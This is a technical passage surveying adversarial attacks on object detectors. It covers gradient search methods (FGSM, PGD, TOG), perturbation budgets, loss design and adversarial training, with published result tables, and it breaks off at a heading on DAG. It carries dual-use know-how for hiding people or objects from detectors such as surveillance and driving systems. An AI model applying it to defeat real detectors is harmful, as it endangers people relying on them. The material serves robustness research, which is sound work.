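FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it can go wrong when the loss function is curved. Carlini and Wagner add that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

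### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

δ ← Π[ δ − α · sign(∇ₓ L_adv(x + δ)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents FGSM as the one-step case of this search.

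The sign step suits an L∞ budget, but other norms need different steps. The table gives the matching step and projection for three norms, where g is the gradient. Its last column shows the result of applying each projection to δ = (−0.3, 0.1) with a budget of 0.2.

| Norm | Step | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −α · sign(g) | Clip every entry to between −ε and ε | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| L2 | −α · g / ‖g‖₂ | If ‖δ‖₂ is above ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ | (−0.190, 0.063) |
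| L1 | Change only the value with the largest gradient | If ‖δ‖₁ is above ε, shrink all entries by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they add up to ε | (−0.2, 0) |

The L∞ projection changes only the entries that are too large. The L2 projection scales down all of δ and keeps its direction. The L1 projection tends to set small entries to zero, which keeps the perturbation sparse. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the one-step version of the L2 rule as Fast Gradient L2.

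The search must also keep the pixel values valid, usually by clipping x + δ to between 0 and 1 after each projection. For L∞, the projection and this clip together give the nearest allowed point. For L2, the clip can only shrink δ, so the result stays within the budget, but it may not be the nearest allowed point.

### Why the step should match the norm

Using the raw gradient for every norm and relying on projection keeps the search within the budget, but can leave much of that budget unused. Suppose that 1% of the 519,168 values have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0.01. The two groups then contribute about equally to the change in loss that an L∞ attack can achieve.

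A sign step moves all the values to the limit and lowers the loss by about 10,330ε. A raw gradient step sized to bring the sensitive values exactly to the limit moves the others by only 0.01ε and lowers the loss by about 5,240ε. The attacker would need around a hundred such steps to bring the other values to the limit.

The opposite mismatch, a sign step under an L2 budget, is worse in this example. With an L2 budget, a step along the gradient lowers the loss by 72.4ε. A sign step of the same L2 length lowers it by only 14.3ε, about a fifth as much, because almost all of the step goes into changing values that barely affect the loss.

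### TOG's ten steps

Chow and colleagues use a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.008 for TOG. A value that keeps moving in the same direction therefore reaches its limit at the fourth step, where the projection clips its total change from 0.032 to 0.031.

The search can use the other six of its ten steps to correct earlier changes. The table shows the change to a single pixel value in three cases: the gradient always pushes it upwards, the push reverses after step 2, or the push reverses after step 4.

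| Step | Never reverses | Reverses after step 2 | Reverses after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.031 | −0.031 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 0.031 | −0.031 | −0.017 |

A value that first moves in the wrong direction can still reach the opposite limit if the gradient reverses early. Crossing from one limit to the other takes eight steps, so a value already at the wrong limit at step 4 has too few steps left to cross.

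The step size α must be large enough to use the budget but small enough to reach values between the limits. With α = 0.0005, ten steps would change a value by at most 0.005, less than a sixth of the budget. With α = 0.062, each step would move a value to one of the limits or leave it unchanged, so after the first step the search could never reach anything in between. Many small steps are safer, but each one requires another forward and backward pass through the detector.

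When TOG computes a single perturbation for use on all images, it takes much smaller steps of 0.0001, so a value in the perturbation needs 310 steps in the same direction to reach its limit. The search can take that many steps because it goes through 12,800 training images up to 50 times. The small steps also keep any one image from having too much influence.

Lébé and colleagues run TOG for 50 steps, PGD for 40 and DAG for 100, and chose these numbers so that the attacks reach the full budget on every model they test. This rules out the simplest kind of failure, stopping before the budget is used up, but as the last column of the table illustrates, further steps may still correct a perturbation that has reached the limit.

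### Where the search starts

TOG starts from the clean image, whereas many versions of PGD start from a random point within the budget. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a survey, calls the random start the main difference between PGD and an older attack, the basic iterative method (BIM). By that definition, TOG's search is closer to BIM, although its steps and projection are the same as PGD's.

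To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images of handwritten digits or small objects. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. The researchers conjecture that no other gradient-based method will do much better than PGD, although they accept that rare, much better solutions could exist.

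These experiments used classifiers. The starting point may matter more for a detector, because new candidates can cross the threshold during the search.

Attackers can restart the search several times and keep the best result. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained to resist attacks. The attack in that paper searches for the smallest perturbation, so it has no fixed budget to limit where a run starts. It starts each new run at a random point half as far from the original image as the best perturbation found so far.

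### When the gradient gives no useful direction

*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) identifies two places where a continuous version of projected gradient search stops. One is a point on the surface of the ball of allowed perturbations where the best direction points straight out, so the projection undoes any further movement. The other is any point where the gradient is zero. The gradient alone is not enough to tell whether such a point is the best solution nearby or a saddle point, where moving in the right direction would still improve the loss.

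Rounding can also make a gradient zero. Suppose an adversarial loss uses the objectness score, which the detector gets by passing a raw number through a sigmoid function. If the raw number is 20, the sigmoid is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, and a sign step does not change the pixels. An attacker can avoid this by using the raw number in the loss.

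Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term gradient masking for defences that hide useful gradients from an attacker. They distinguish several causes:

- Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. For example, a detector that first rounds its input to fewer brightness levels has a zero derivative almost everywhere.
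- Stochastic gradients come from random operations, such as resizing the image by a random amount before detection. The gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- Vanishing gradients shrink towards zero on their way back through the network.

Masking only makes a detector look robust. Wiyatno and colleagues report that researchers got past several defences that relied on masking shortly after ICLR 2018, a major conference, accepted them.

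Thresholding and NMS could cause the same problem in an ordinary detector, since they either keep a box or delete it. Chow and colleagues avoid this by computing TOG's loss from the candidate boxes before either step.

Running a vanishing attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5 is a simple check for these faults. That budget is large enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle with nothing to detect. If the attack still fails, the fault is almost certainly in the loss or the search.

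### Changing only a few pixels

With an L0 limit, the attacker has to decide which pixels to change as well as how to change them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, separate the two decisions by writing the perturbation as

δ = t ⊙ M, subject to: M selects at most N₀ pixels

The mask M has a 1 for each pixel that may change and a 0 for every other pixel. The texture t holds the changes, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The limit applies only to the mask, so the selected pixels can take any valid colour.

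Once the mask is fixed, an ordinary gradient search can find the texture, with pixel values clipped to the valid range. Choosing the mask is much harder because an object that covers 10,000 pixels has more than 10^860 possible masks of 500 pixels, and the choice has no gradient, since each pixel is either in the mask or not.

*Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection* (2021), the first version of this work, proposed starting from the object's outline. The 2023 version gets the outline from image segmentation and tests whether it is a good place to attack. On 500 images and nine detectors, changes around the outline were more effective on average than changes inside or outside it. The advantage over changes inside the outline was tiny for YOLOv3 (31.05 against 30.72 on a scale from 0 to 100) and clearer for DETR (14.85 against 11.95).

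Zhang and colleagues then tried to hide people in 1,000 COCO images while changing at most 5% of each person's area. The table gives the percentage of people that three of the detectors still detected, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Pixels the attack may change | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 92.1 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| One square patch | 11.5 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
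| A 2×2 grid of lines | 0.2 | 28.3 | 75.3 |
| The outline, fixed | 0.7 | 9.7 | 25.3 |
| Scattered, Carlini-Wagner L0 attack | 0.6 | 13.1 | 46.6 |
| Scattered, PGD₀ | 0.3 | 8.8 | 21.8 |
| The outline, then pixels sampled near it | 0.1 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The choice of pixels matters a lot. DETR missed about 5% of people when the attacker used a square patch and about 75% when the attacker used the same number of pixels along the outline.

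The advantage of the outline over scattered pixels is less clear. PGD₀, a version of PGD that selects a given number of pixels to change at each step, did slightly better than the fixed outline on all three detectors. The version with sampling did best, but it made another attempt, with new pixels, on every person the fixed outline had failed to hide.

An L0 limit doesn't restrict how much each pixel changes, so an L0 attack need not be faint. Changing 500 pixels by 0.5 in every colour channel gives an L2 norm of 19.4, not far below the 22.6 from changing every channel of every pixel in a 416×416 image by 8/255. But the L∞ norm of the L0 perturbation is 0.5, and its changes are easy to see.

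### Limits for one object or region

The same kind of mask can confine any perturbation to part of an image. After each step, the attacker sets the perturbation to zero outside the region and applies the usual projection inside it. For a 100×100 region of a 416×416 image, the attacker can change 30,000 of the 519,168 values, or 5.8%. An L∞ budget of 8/255 then allows an L2 norm of up to 5.4.

In a linear model, restricting an L∞ attack to a region reduces its effect to ε times the sum of the absolute gradients inside that region. The attack therefore keeps more of its effect when the region contains the pixels to which the detector is most sensitive. A region around the object usually includes many of these pixels, but a detector also uses the surroundings. Winter and colleagues list attacks that place patches in the background or near an object without overlapping it.

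If the limit depends on the size of each object, the budget differs between objects. At 5% of the area, the attacker can change 20 pixels of an object that covers 400 pixels and 3,000 pixels of one that covers 60,000. The total budget for an image also grows with the number of objects the attacker wants to hide. Winter and colleagues name the inconsistent use of perturbation limits as one reason published attacks are hard to compare.

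### A penalty on complicated patterns in video

The Lp norms don't depend on how the changes are arranged. Shuffling the entries of δ leaves all four norms the same, even though it can turn a regular pattern into noise. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, use a measure that does depend on the arrangement. They search for one perturbation that hides objects in every frame of a video from a fixed camera.

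They treat each colour channel of the perturbation as a matrix with one entry per pixel. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which repeats a single row profile down the image at varying strengths. The singular values of the matrix give the strengths of these patterns, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

‖δ‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ

Two small matrices show the difference:

| Matrix | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
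|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2.83 |

Every Lp norm is the same for these two matrices, but the first has a lower nuclear norm because it consists of a single pattern. The gap grows with matrix size. In a 256×256 matrix of entries 1 and −1, a complicated pattern can have a nuclear norm up to 16 times that of a simple one.

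Jacob and colleagues use a weighted sum instead of a fixed budget. They minimise

−(average attack loss over all frames) + Σ [ λ₁‖δᶜ‖_* + (λ₂/2)‖δᶜ‖_F² ]

where the sum runs over the colour channels δᶜ and ‖·‖_F is the L2 norm of the entries. At each step, the nuclear-norm term removes any pattern whose strength is at most λ₁, and the other term keeps the remaining patterns from growing too strong.

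They tested the attack on Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. On the PETS 2009 surveillance dataset, the attack reduced the number of boxes the detector reported to 6% of the number on the clean video. The best version of a rival attack, which runs PGD on a low-rank perturbation, reduced it only to 63%, even though its perturbation had a larger nuclear norm (60.3 against 41.3). Keeping only the strongest pattern lowered the nuclear norm of the new attack to 17.7, but the detector then reported 45% as many boxes as on the clean video.

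Jacob and colleagues argue that L1 attacks on video leave flickering marks behind moving objects, whereas their own perturbations look more regular and lie mostly in the background. Their evidence is a visual comparison, as the table of results does not include an L1 attack. They acknowledge that their attack is sensitive to the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which they set separately for each dataset, and that it assumes a stationary camera.

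### A limit on the signal-to-noise ratio

Li and colleagues limit R-AP with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n

If every value changes by 10 grey levels up or down, the mean squared error (MSE) is 100 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(650.25), or about 28.1 dB. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, so the attacker must keep the PSNR above a threshold.

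For an image of known size, PSNR and the L2 norm of the perturbation can each be computed from the other. The square root of the MSE is the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, so a fixed PSNR threshold is an L2 budget that grows in proportion to √n. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 30 dB because lossy image compression typically gives values between 30 and 50 dB. This threshold allows a root-mean-square change of up to 8.06 grey levels. Any perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 meets it, since changing every value by the full 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.07 dB.

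R-AP measures PSNR only on luminance, a weighted average of the three colours that approximates brightness. The usual weight for blue is 11.4%, so changing every blue value by 10 levels changes the luminance by only 1.14 levels and gives a PSNR of 47 dB. The attacker can therefore alter colours considerably before reaching the limit.

R-AP takes L2 steps of length 30 on the 0–255 scale, clips the pixel values, and stops if the PSNR falls below 30 dB. It does not project the perturbation back into the budget. PGD does, so it could keep improving the perturbation along the edge of the budget after reaching the limit.

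The difference did not affect the published results, because every search ran for its maximum of 210 steps without reaching the PSNR limit. The step size and the number of steps limited the perturbation instead, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Even if all 210 steps pointed in the same direction, their total L2 length would be 6,300. On a 640×480 colour image, a common size in COCO, this is a root-mean-square change of about 6.6 grey levels per value, below the 8.06 that the threshold allows.

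## Turning the detector's training loss into an adversarial loss

The developer of a detector has already written a function that measures how wrong its output is. An attacker who has the weights can reuse this training loss. During training, the developer keeps the images fixed and moves the weights W against the gradient of the loss:

W ← W − α · ∂L/∂W

The attacker keeps W fixed and moves the image:

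x′ ← Π[ x′ − α · sign(∂L*/∂x′) ]

Here x′ is the attacked image, L* is the adversarial loss and Π is the projection back inside the distance limit, as in PGD. Chow and colleagues describe TOG as the training process in reverse.

The attacker either minimises the loss with a false target that describes the output they want, or maximises the loss with the correct labels by reversing its sign. Lu and colleagues used a near-zero vector as a false target against YOLO.

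### TOG's loss for each goal

Chow and colleagues published two versions of TOG in 2020. The table compares the losses in the April paper, *TOG*, with those in the July paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*. The whole loss is the sum of the objectness, localisation and classification terms.

| Goal | April 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Minimise the whole loss, with no objects as the target | Minimise the objectness term, with no objects as the target |
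| Fabrication | Maximise the whole loss, with the clean detections as labels | Maximise the objectness term, with no objects as the target |
| Mislabelling | Minimise the whole loss, with new classes on the original boxes | The same |
| Untargeted | No separate loss | Maximise the whole loss, with the true objects as labels |

In a mislabelling attack, the localisation and objectness terms keep the boxes in place. If the labels are the detector's own clean boxes, the localisation term starts at zero and has no gradient. It grows only when a box moves, and its gradient then pulls the box back.

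### One candidate box with an empty target

The objectness term shows how the same loss can remove boxes or create them. The detector computes a candidate's objectness score o by passing a raw score z through the sigmoid function, o = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the target contains no objects, the correct answer for every candidate is 0, and binary cross-entropy gives

ℓ = −log(1 − o), with dℓ/dz = o

The derivative is always positive. Minimising ℓ therefore lowers the raw score, and maximising ℓ raises it.

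Suppose each step changes the raw score by 1.5. The table shows, at each step, a box around the dog as the attacker minimises the loss and a candidate on empty grass as the attacker maximises it.

| Steps | Dog: objectness | Dog: loss | Grass: objectness | Grass: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.75 |

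With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the dog's box disappears at the second step. The candidate on the grass may take more steps to appear, because YOLOv3 compares the threshold with the objectness score multiplied by the best class score. If the best class score on the grass is 0.5, the product after three steps is only 0.42. Lowering objectness below the threshold always removes a YOLOv3 box, because the class score cannot exceed 1, but raising objectness above the threshold may not create one.

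The same construction works for DETR, which has no objectness score. With an empty target, the correct answer for every slot is "no object", so the loss is the sum of −log p(no object) over the slots. DETR's training loss divides this sum by ten, which doesn't change the sign step. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors. AFOG optimises a detection loss and learns a map that concentrates the perturbation on the most vulnerable parts of the image.

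### How much the two versions of TOG differ

For the vanishing attack on YOLOv3, the April and July losses give the same steps. The localisation and classification terms cover only candidates with an assigned object. With an empty target, no candidate has one, so both terms are zero. The whole loss is then the objectness term times a constant, which does not affect the sign step.

The April fabrication loss raises objectness on the background but lowers it on the objects the detector found in the clean image, and it also pushes the boxes and classes of those objects away from the original predictions. The July fabrication loss raises objectness everywhere, including on the real objects.

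The table gives mAP on Pascal VOC, in percent, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and ten steps. VOC's usual IoU threshold is 0.5. Where a detector has two clean scores, the first is from April and the second from July.

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing, April | Vanishing, July | Fabrication, April | Fabrication, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | 83.43 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | 72.51 / 71.84 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 3.37 | 0.17 |
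| SSD300 | 78.09 / 76.11 | 5.58 | 5.54 | 7.34 | 0.57 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 6.23 | 8.34 | 0.50 |

The vanishing results are close for three of the four detectors, as expected from the algebra. The gap for SSD512 probably comes from something other than the written loss. Clean mAP changed, so the set-up was not identical, and the fabrication columns are not a controlled test of the two losses either. Still, the July version lowered mAP further on all four detectors.

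In July, Chow and colleagues also attacked Faster R-CNN, and TOG's vanishing attack reduced its mAP from 67.37 to 0.14. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), a study of patches, argues that lowering objectness may not hide an object from Faster R-CNN because a second stage still classifies each region. TOG's result suggests that the second stage is less of an obstacle when the attacker can change the whole image.

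The mAP scores overstate how precisely the attack mislabelled objects. When the attacker targeted the class the detector ranked least likely, fewer than 80% of the objects were given that class, although nearly all were given a wrong label.

Untargeted TOG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 2.64 in ten steps. DAG reduced it to 3.56 and R-AP to 4.78, each in more than 30 steps. But DAG changed the images much less than TOG did, so the comparison doesn't show which attack has the better loss. The structural similarity to the clean image was 0.999 for DAG and 0.862 for TOG, where 1 means identical.

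These figures describe one group's models in 2020. Others have since re-run TOG on different implementations, and the section on reported budgets and success rates compares the results.

### Do the loss terms pull the image in the same direction?

Untargeted TOG adds all three terms together, which is a poor choice if a pixel change that raises one term tends to lower another. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) examined whether this happens with the two terms in SSD's loss, classification and localisation. SSD has no objectness term, and its classification term includes a background class.

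Zhang and Wang first attacked the detector with each loss term separately, using a single step and an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. They measured the results before NMS, on candidates whose anchor boxes had an IoU above 0.5 with a true object. Each attack reduced both the classification accuracy and the average IoU of the predicted boxes. They attribute this to the layers that classification and localization share.

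Next, they plotted the two gradients against each other, one dot per pixel value. If the gradients had matched, the dots would have formed a diagonal line. Instead, the dots were scattered and the two gradients had different ranges.

Finally, they attacked one image many times from random starting points and mapped the results in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. The perturbed images from the classification and localisation attacks formed two groups that partly overlapped.

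Adding the gradients is not necessarily a mistake, even though the plots show that they differ. Suppose an image has three pixel values, and the gradient is (4, −1, 1) for the classification loss and (−1, 3, 1) for the localisation loss. The table shows how each loss changes after a sign step of size ε, if both losses are linear.

| Step follows | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
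| Classification gradient | +6ε | −3ε | +3ε |
| Localisation gradient | −4ε | +5ε | +ε |
| Sum of the gradients | +4ε | +3ε | +7ε |

The gradients disagree on two of the three values, and each single-task step lowers the other loss. The combined step raises both.

The weights of the loss terms also affect the attack. If the attacker multiplies the classification loss by a weight between 0.25 and 3, the combined step stays the same. Above 3, it is identical to the classification step, and below 0.25 it is identical to the localisation step. A summed loss can therefore produce a single-task attack when one gradient is much larger than the other, which could well happen given the different ranges that Zhang and Wang found. Developers choose weights that work well for training, and these may not suit an attack.

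### Keeping the stronger of two perturbations

Zhang and Wang avoid the sum when they compute the perturbation. Their aim is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the detector on attacked images to make it more robust. For each training image, their method does the following:

1. It starts from a random point within the budget.
2. It takes one sign step to raise the classification loss and, separately, one to raise the localisation loss.
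3. It computes the whole loss on both results and trains on the image with the higher loss.

Both candidates lie within the budget, so an exact search could always find an image whose total loss is at least as high as either candidate's. The rule can therefore help only if the real search is imperfect or if the highest-loss images are not the best ones to train on.

Zhang and Wang trained SSD on VOC with several kinds of perturbation. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacks have an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels.

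| Perturbations used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of the two losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

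Training on the stronger perturbation beat training on the sum in every column. Zhang and Wang attribute the sum's poor results to conflicting gradients. Training on the stronger perturbation showed its clearest gain over single-task training against the classification attack, where it scored 5.4 points more than the next-best method. Against the localisation attack, it did no better than training on classification alone. All four kinds of adversarial training lowered clean mAP by at least 20 points.

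The rule also helped on COCO, a harder dataset. Under R-AP, SSD's mAP rose from 2.8 to 16.5, but its clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8.

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) supports the case against attacking the summed loss. Training on such attacks did about as well as training on attacks against the classification loss alone, or worse. Its final method keeps the stronger of two perturbations, as Zhang and Wang do.

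Other training choices can matter more than this rule. Lébé and colleagues repeated Zhang and Wang's training with L2 perturbations, with and without batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. Removing these layers raised mAP from 46.6 to 64.1 on clean images and from 7.5 to 16.8 under a classification attack with an L2 budget of 5.

### Capping each term before adding

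Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, object that a perturbation computed from one term may not attack the other effectively. They add the terms, but first cap each one:

L* = min(L_cls, β) + min(L_loc, β)

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises the sum of the two terms can keep raising one while neglecting the other. Capping each term at β prevents this, because a term's gradient becomes zero once it reaches the cap, and the search then works only on the other term. Chen and colleagues use β = 6, which the classification loss for a single object reaches when the probability of the true class falls to e^(−6), or about 0.25%. Lowering that probability further would gain the attacker almost nothing.

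They trained SSD on VOC with different caps and attacked it with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8 grey levels. The table shows mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for these models and for their own version of Zhang and Wang's method.

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no cap | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| Sum, cap of 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
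| Sum, cap of 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| Sum, cap of 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| Stronger of two perturbations | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| Sum, cap of 6 for each object | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 |

A cap of 6 improved on the uncapped sum under both attacks, but the stronger-of-two rule still did slightly better. The sum did better than that rule only when Chen and colleagues capped the terms separately for each object. Clean mAP fell steadily as the cap rose from 2 to 8 but recovered with no cap. This pattern is hard to explain, so some of the differences may be noise.

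The two approaches were about equally strong as attacks on an ordinary SSD. Using the stronger of two perturbations reduced mAP to 1.1, and summing the terms with a cap for each object reduced it to 1.5. Whether to add the terms seems to matter more for training a detector on the perturbations than for attacking an undefended one.

### The case for objectness alone

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked each of the three terms in YOLOv4's loss separately and then their sum. One of these terms is objectness, which neither Zhang and Wang nor Chen and colleagues had available to test. Each attack maximised its loss with the true labels. The table shows how many points of mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 each attack removed, with an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. COCO_traffic is a subset of COCO with eight classes that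 matter for driving.

| Dataset and search | Localisation | Classification | Sum of all three | Objectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, one step | 10.44 | 9.65 | 22.04 | 27.31 |
| KITTI, ten steps | 10.66 | 9.59 | 55.48 | 55.83 |
| COCO_traffic, one step | 3.30 | 3.22 | 12.33 | 12.45 |
| COCO_traffic, ten steps | 3.24 | 3.58 | 46.88 | 47.08 |

The clean mAP was 80.10 on KITTI and 66.10 on COCO_traffic. Choi and Tian call the objectness attack 45.17% and 43.50% more effective than the alternatives, but these figures are differences in mAP points. The objectness attack removed about five times as much mAP as the next-best single loss term on KITTI and about 13 times as much on COCO_traffic.

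Adding the other two terms to the objectness loss never helped. With ten steps, the sum of all three did almost exactly as well as objectness alone, and with one step on KITTI it did five points worse.

One likely reason is that the objectness term covers every candidate, not only those with an assigned object, so maximising it can hide real objects and create false ones across the whole image. In Choi and Tian's sample images, the objectness attack produced many more false boxes than the other two.

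Choi and Tian offer another explanation, based on a t-SNE map for one KITTI image. The perturbed images from the classification and localisation attacks formed separate groups, and those from the objectness attack lay between them and overlapped both. Choi and Tian suggest that an objectness attack is therefore more likely to harm all three parts of the output. A map of one image is weak evidence, and they acknowledge that the gap between the two groups does not rule out an attack that harms both classification and localisation.

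These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and Wang, whose classification attack alone reduced SSD's mAP to 1.5. The background class explains much of the difference, because it makes SSD's classification term also determine whether a box contains an object, which YOLO does with a separate objectness term. It does not explain why the localisation attack reduced SSD's mAP to 0.0 but lowered YOLOv4's by only about 11 points on KITTI. The two detectors use different localisation losses, and the studies also used different data.

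Results from patch attacks also support targeting the objectness score. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that an early patch attack was tested with three losses based on the detector's scores. Minimising the highest objectness score worked best, and many later attacks adopted this loss.

Choi and Tian also trained YOLOv4 on different perturbations. The table gives mAP under a ten-step objectness attack with a budget of 4 grey levels.

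| Perturbations used in training | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Localisation only | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Classification only | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Objectness only | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Sum of all three | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Stronger of classification and localisation | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| Strongest of all three | 42.26 | 34.77 |

Here, training on the sum did better than Zhang and Wang's rule on both datasets, the reverse of the result on SSD. Training on objectness alone was clearly best on KITTI, but that model had an advantage because the test used the same kind of attack it had faced in training. On COCO_traffic, all the adversarially trained models scored within about three points of one another.

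### When cross-entropy concentrates on the wrong boxes

The search depends on the form of each loss term as well as on which terms are chosen. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the candidates' raw scores, where each candidate's weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score. The sign step ignores the size of this weight when there is only one box, but with several boxes the weights determine which ones the search concentrates on.

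An attacker who wants to lower objectness can minimise any of the losses in this table. The entries are the weights.

| Objectness o | False target: −log(1 − o) | Reversed sign: log o | The score itself: o | Raw score: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |

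The false target puts the most weight on the boxes the detector is most sure of, which are the ones the attacker still has to remove. Reversing the sign of the training loss instead puts nearly all the weight on boxes that have already disappeared. This happens because cross-entropy is nearly flat (saturated) when the detector is confident and correct, so a box it still detects confidently has almost no influence on the search.

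This can move a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose boxes A and B have objectness scores of 0.98 and 0.05, and raising one pixel's value raises A's raw score and lowers B's by the same amount. With the reversed sign, the weights are 0.02 for A and 0.95 for B, so the attacker raises the pixel. This increases A's score further in order to suppress B, which the detector no longer reports. With the false target, the weights are 0.98 and 0.05, so the attacker correctly lowers the pixel.

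R-AP minimises log o, but in Chow and colleagues' summary of the attack, the sum includes only proposals that the RPN still classifies as foreground, so box B would not count. Capping each object's loss has a similar effect, although it only removes boxes whose loss is already very high.

Saturation also affects the classification term. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that maximising this term is only an indirect way to make an object disappear or change class. If the detector scores each class separately with a sigmoid, the direction that raises the loss fastest is

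−(1 − p_true) ∇z_true + Σ p_c ∇z_c

where the sum runs over the wrong classes c, and p and z are the class scores after and before the sigmoid. Suppose a dog has scores of 0.9 for "dog", 0.3 for "horse" and 0.2 for "bear". The weights are then −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the search mostly raises the two wrong classes and barely lowers the correct one. This does not help an attacker who wants the dog to vanish. An attacker who wants a horse gets a bear mixed in.

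Losses on raw scores avoid this. To turn the dog into a horse, the attacker can minimise z_dog − z_horse, which gives the two classes equal and opposite weights however confident the detector is. Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers uses a similar difference and stops lowering it once it passes a set margin. DAG minimises the correct class's score minus that of a randomly chosen wrong class, summed over all foreground proposals.

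For vanishing, the attacker can minimise raw objectness, but a plain sum over all candidates works badly. In the example with boxes A and B, the two effects cancel and the pixel does not move. In a full YOLOv3 output, more than ten thousand background candidates would each have the same weight as the seven boxes around the person. A cut-off t solves both problems:

L* = Σ max(0, zᵢ − t)

Every candidate above the cut-off t has a weight of 1, and every candidate below it has a weight of 0. The cut-off should be somewhat below the detection threshold, as in Xie and colleagues' attack on CenterNet.

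## Choosing which candidate boxes the loss counts

A score cut-off such as t determines which boxes count at one step of the search, but the boxes change as the image changes. YOLOv3 always outputs the same 10,647 candidates, each tied to its own grid cell and template, and only their scores and shapes vary. Faster R-CNN's candidates are less stable because its region proposal network (RPN) produces a new list of regions for every attacked image.

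If S is the set of boxes the loss counts, the attacker minimises

L_adv(x + δ) = Σ ℓᵢ(x + δ), where i runs over S

An attacker who chooses S only once, on the clean image, may miss a neighbouring box that takes over as the object's detection, as box 2 did in the two-box example. Choosing S again at every step changes the function the attacker is minimising, so one step can undo the progress of the previous one. Counting every box avoids both problems, but the boxes that matter may then have little influence on the search.

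### DAG: a false label for every proposal

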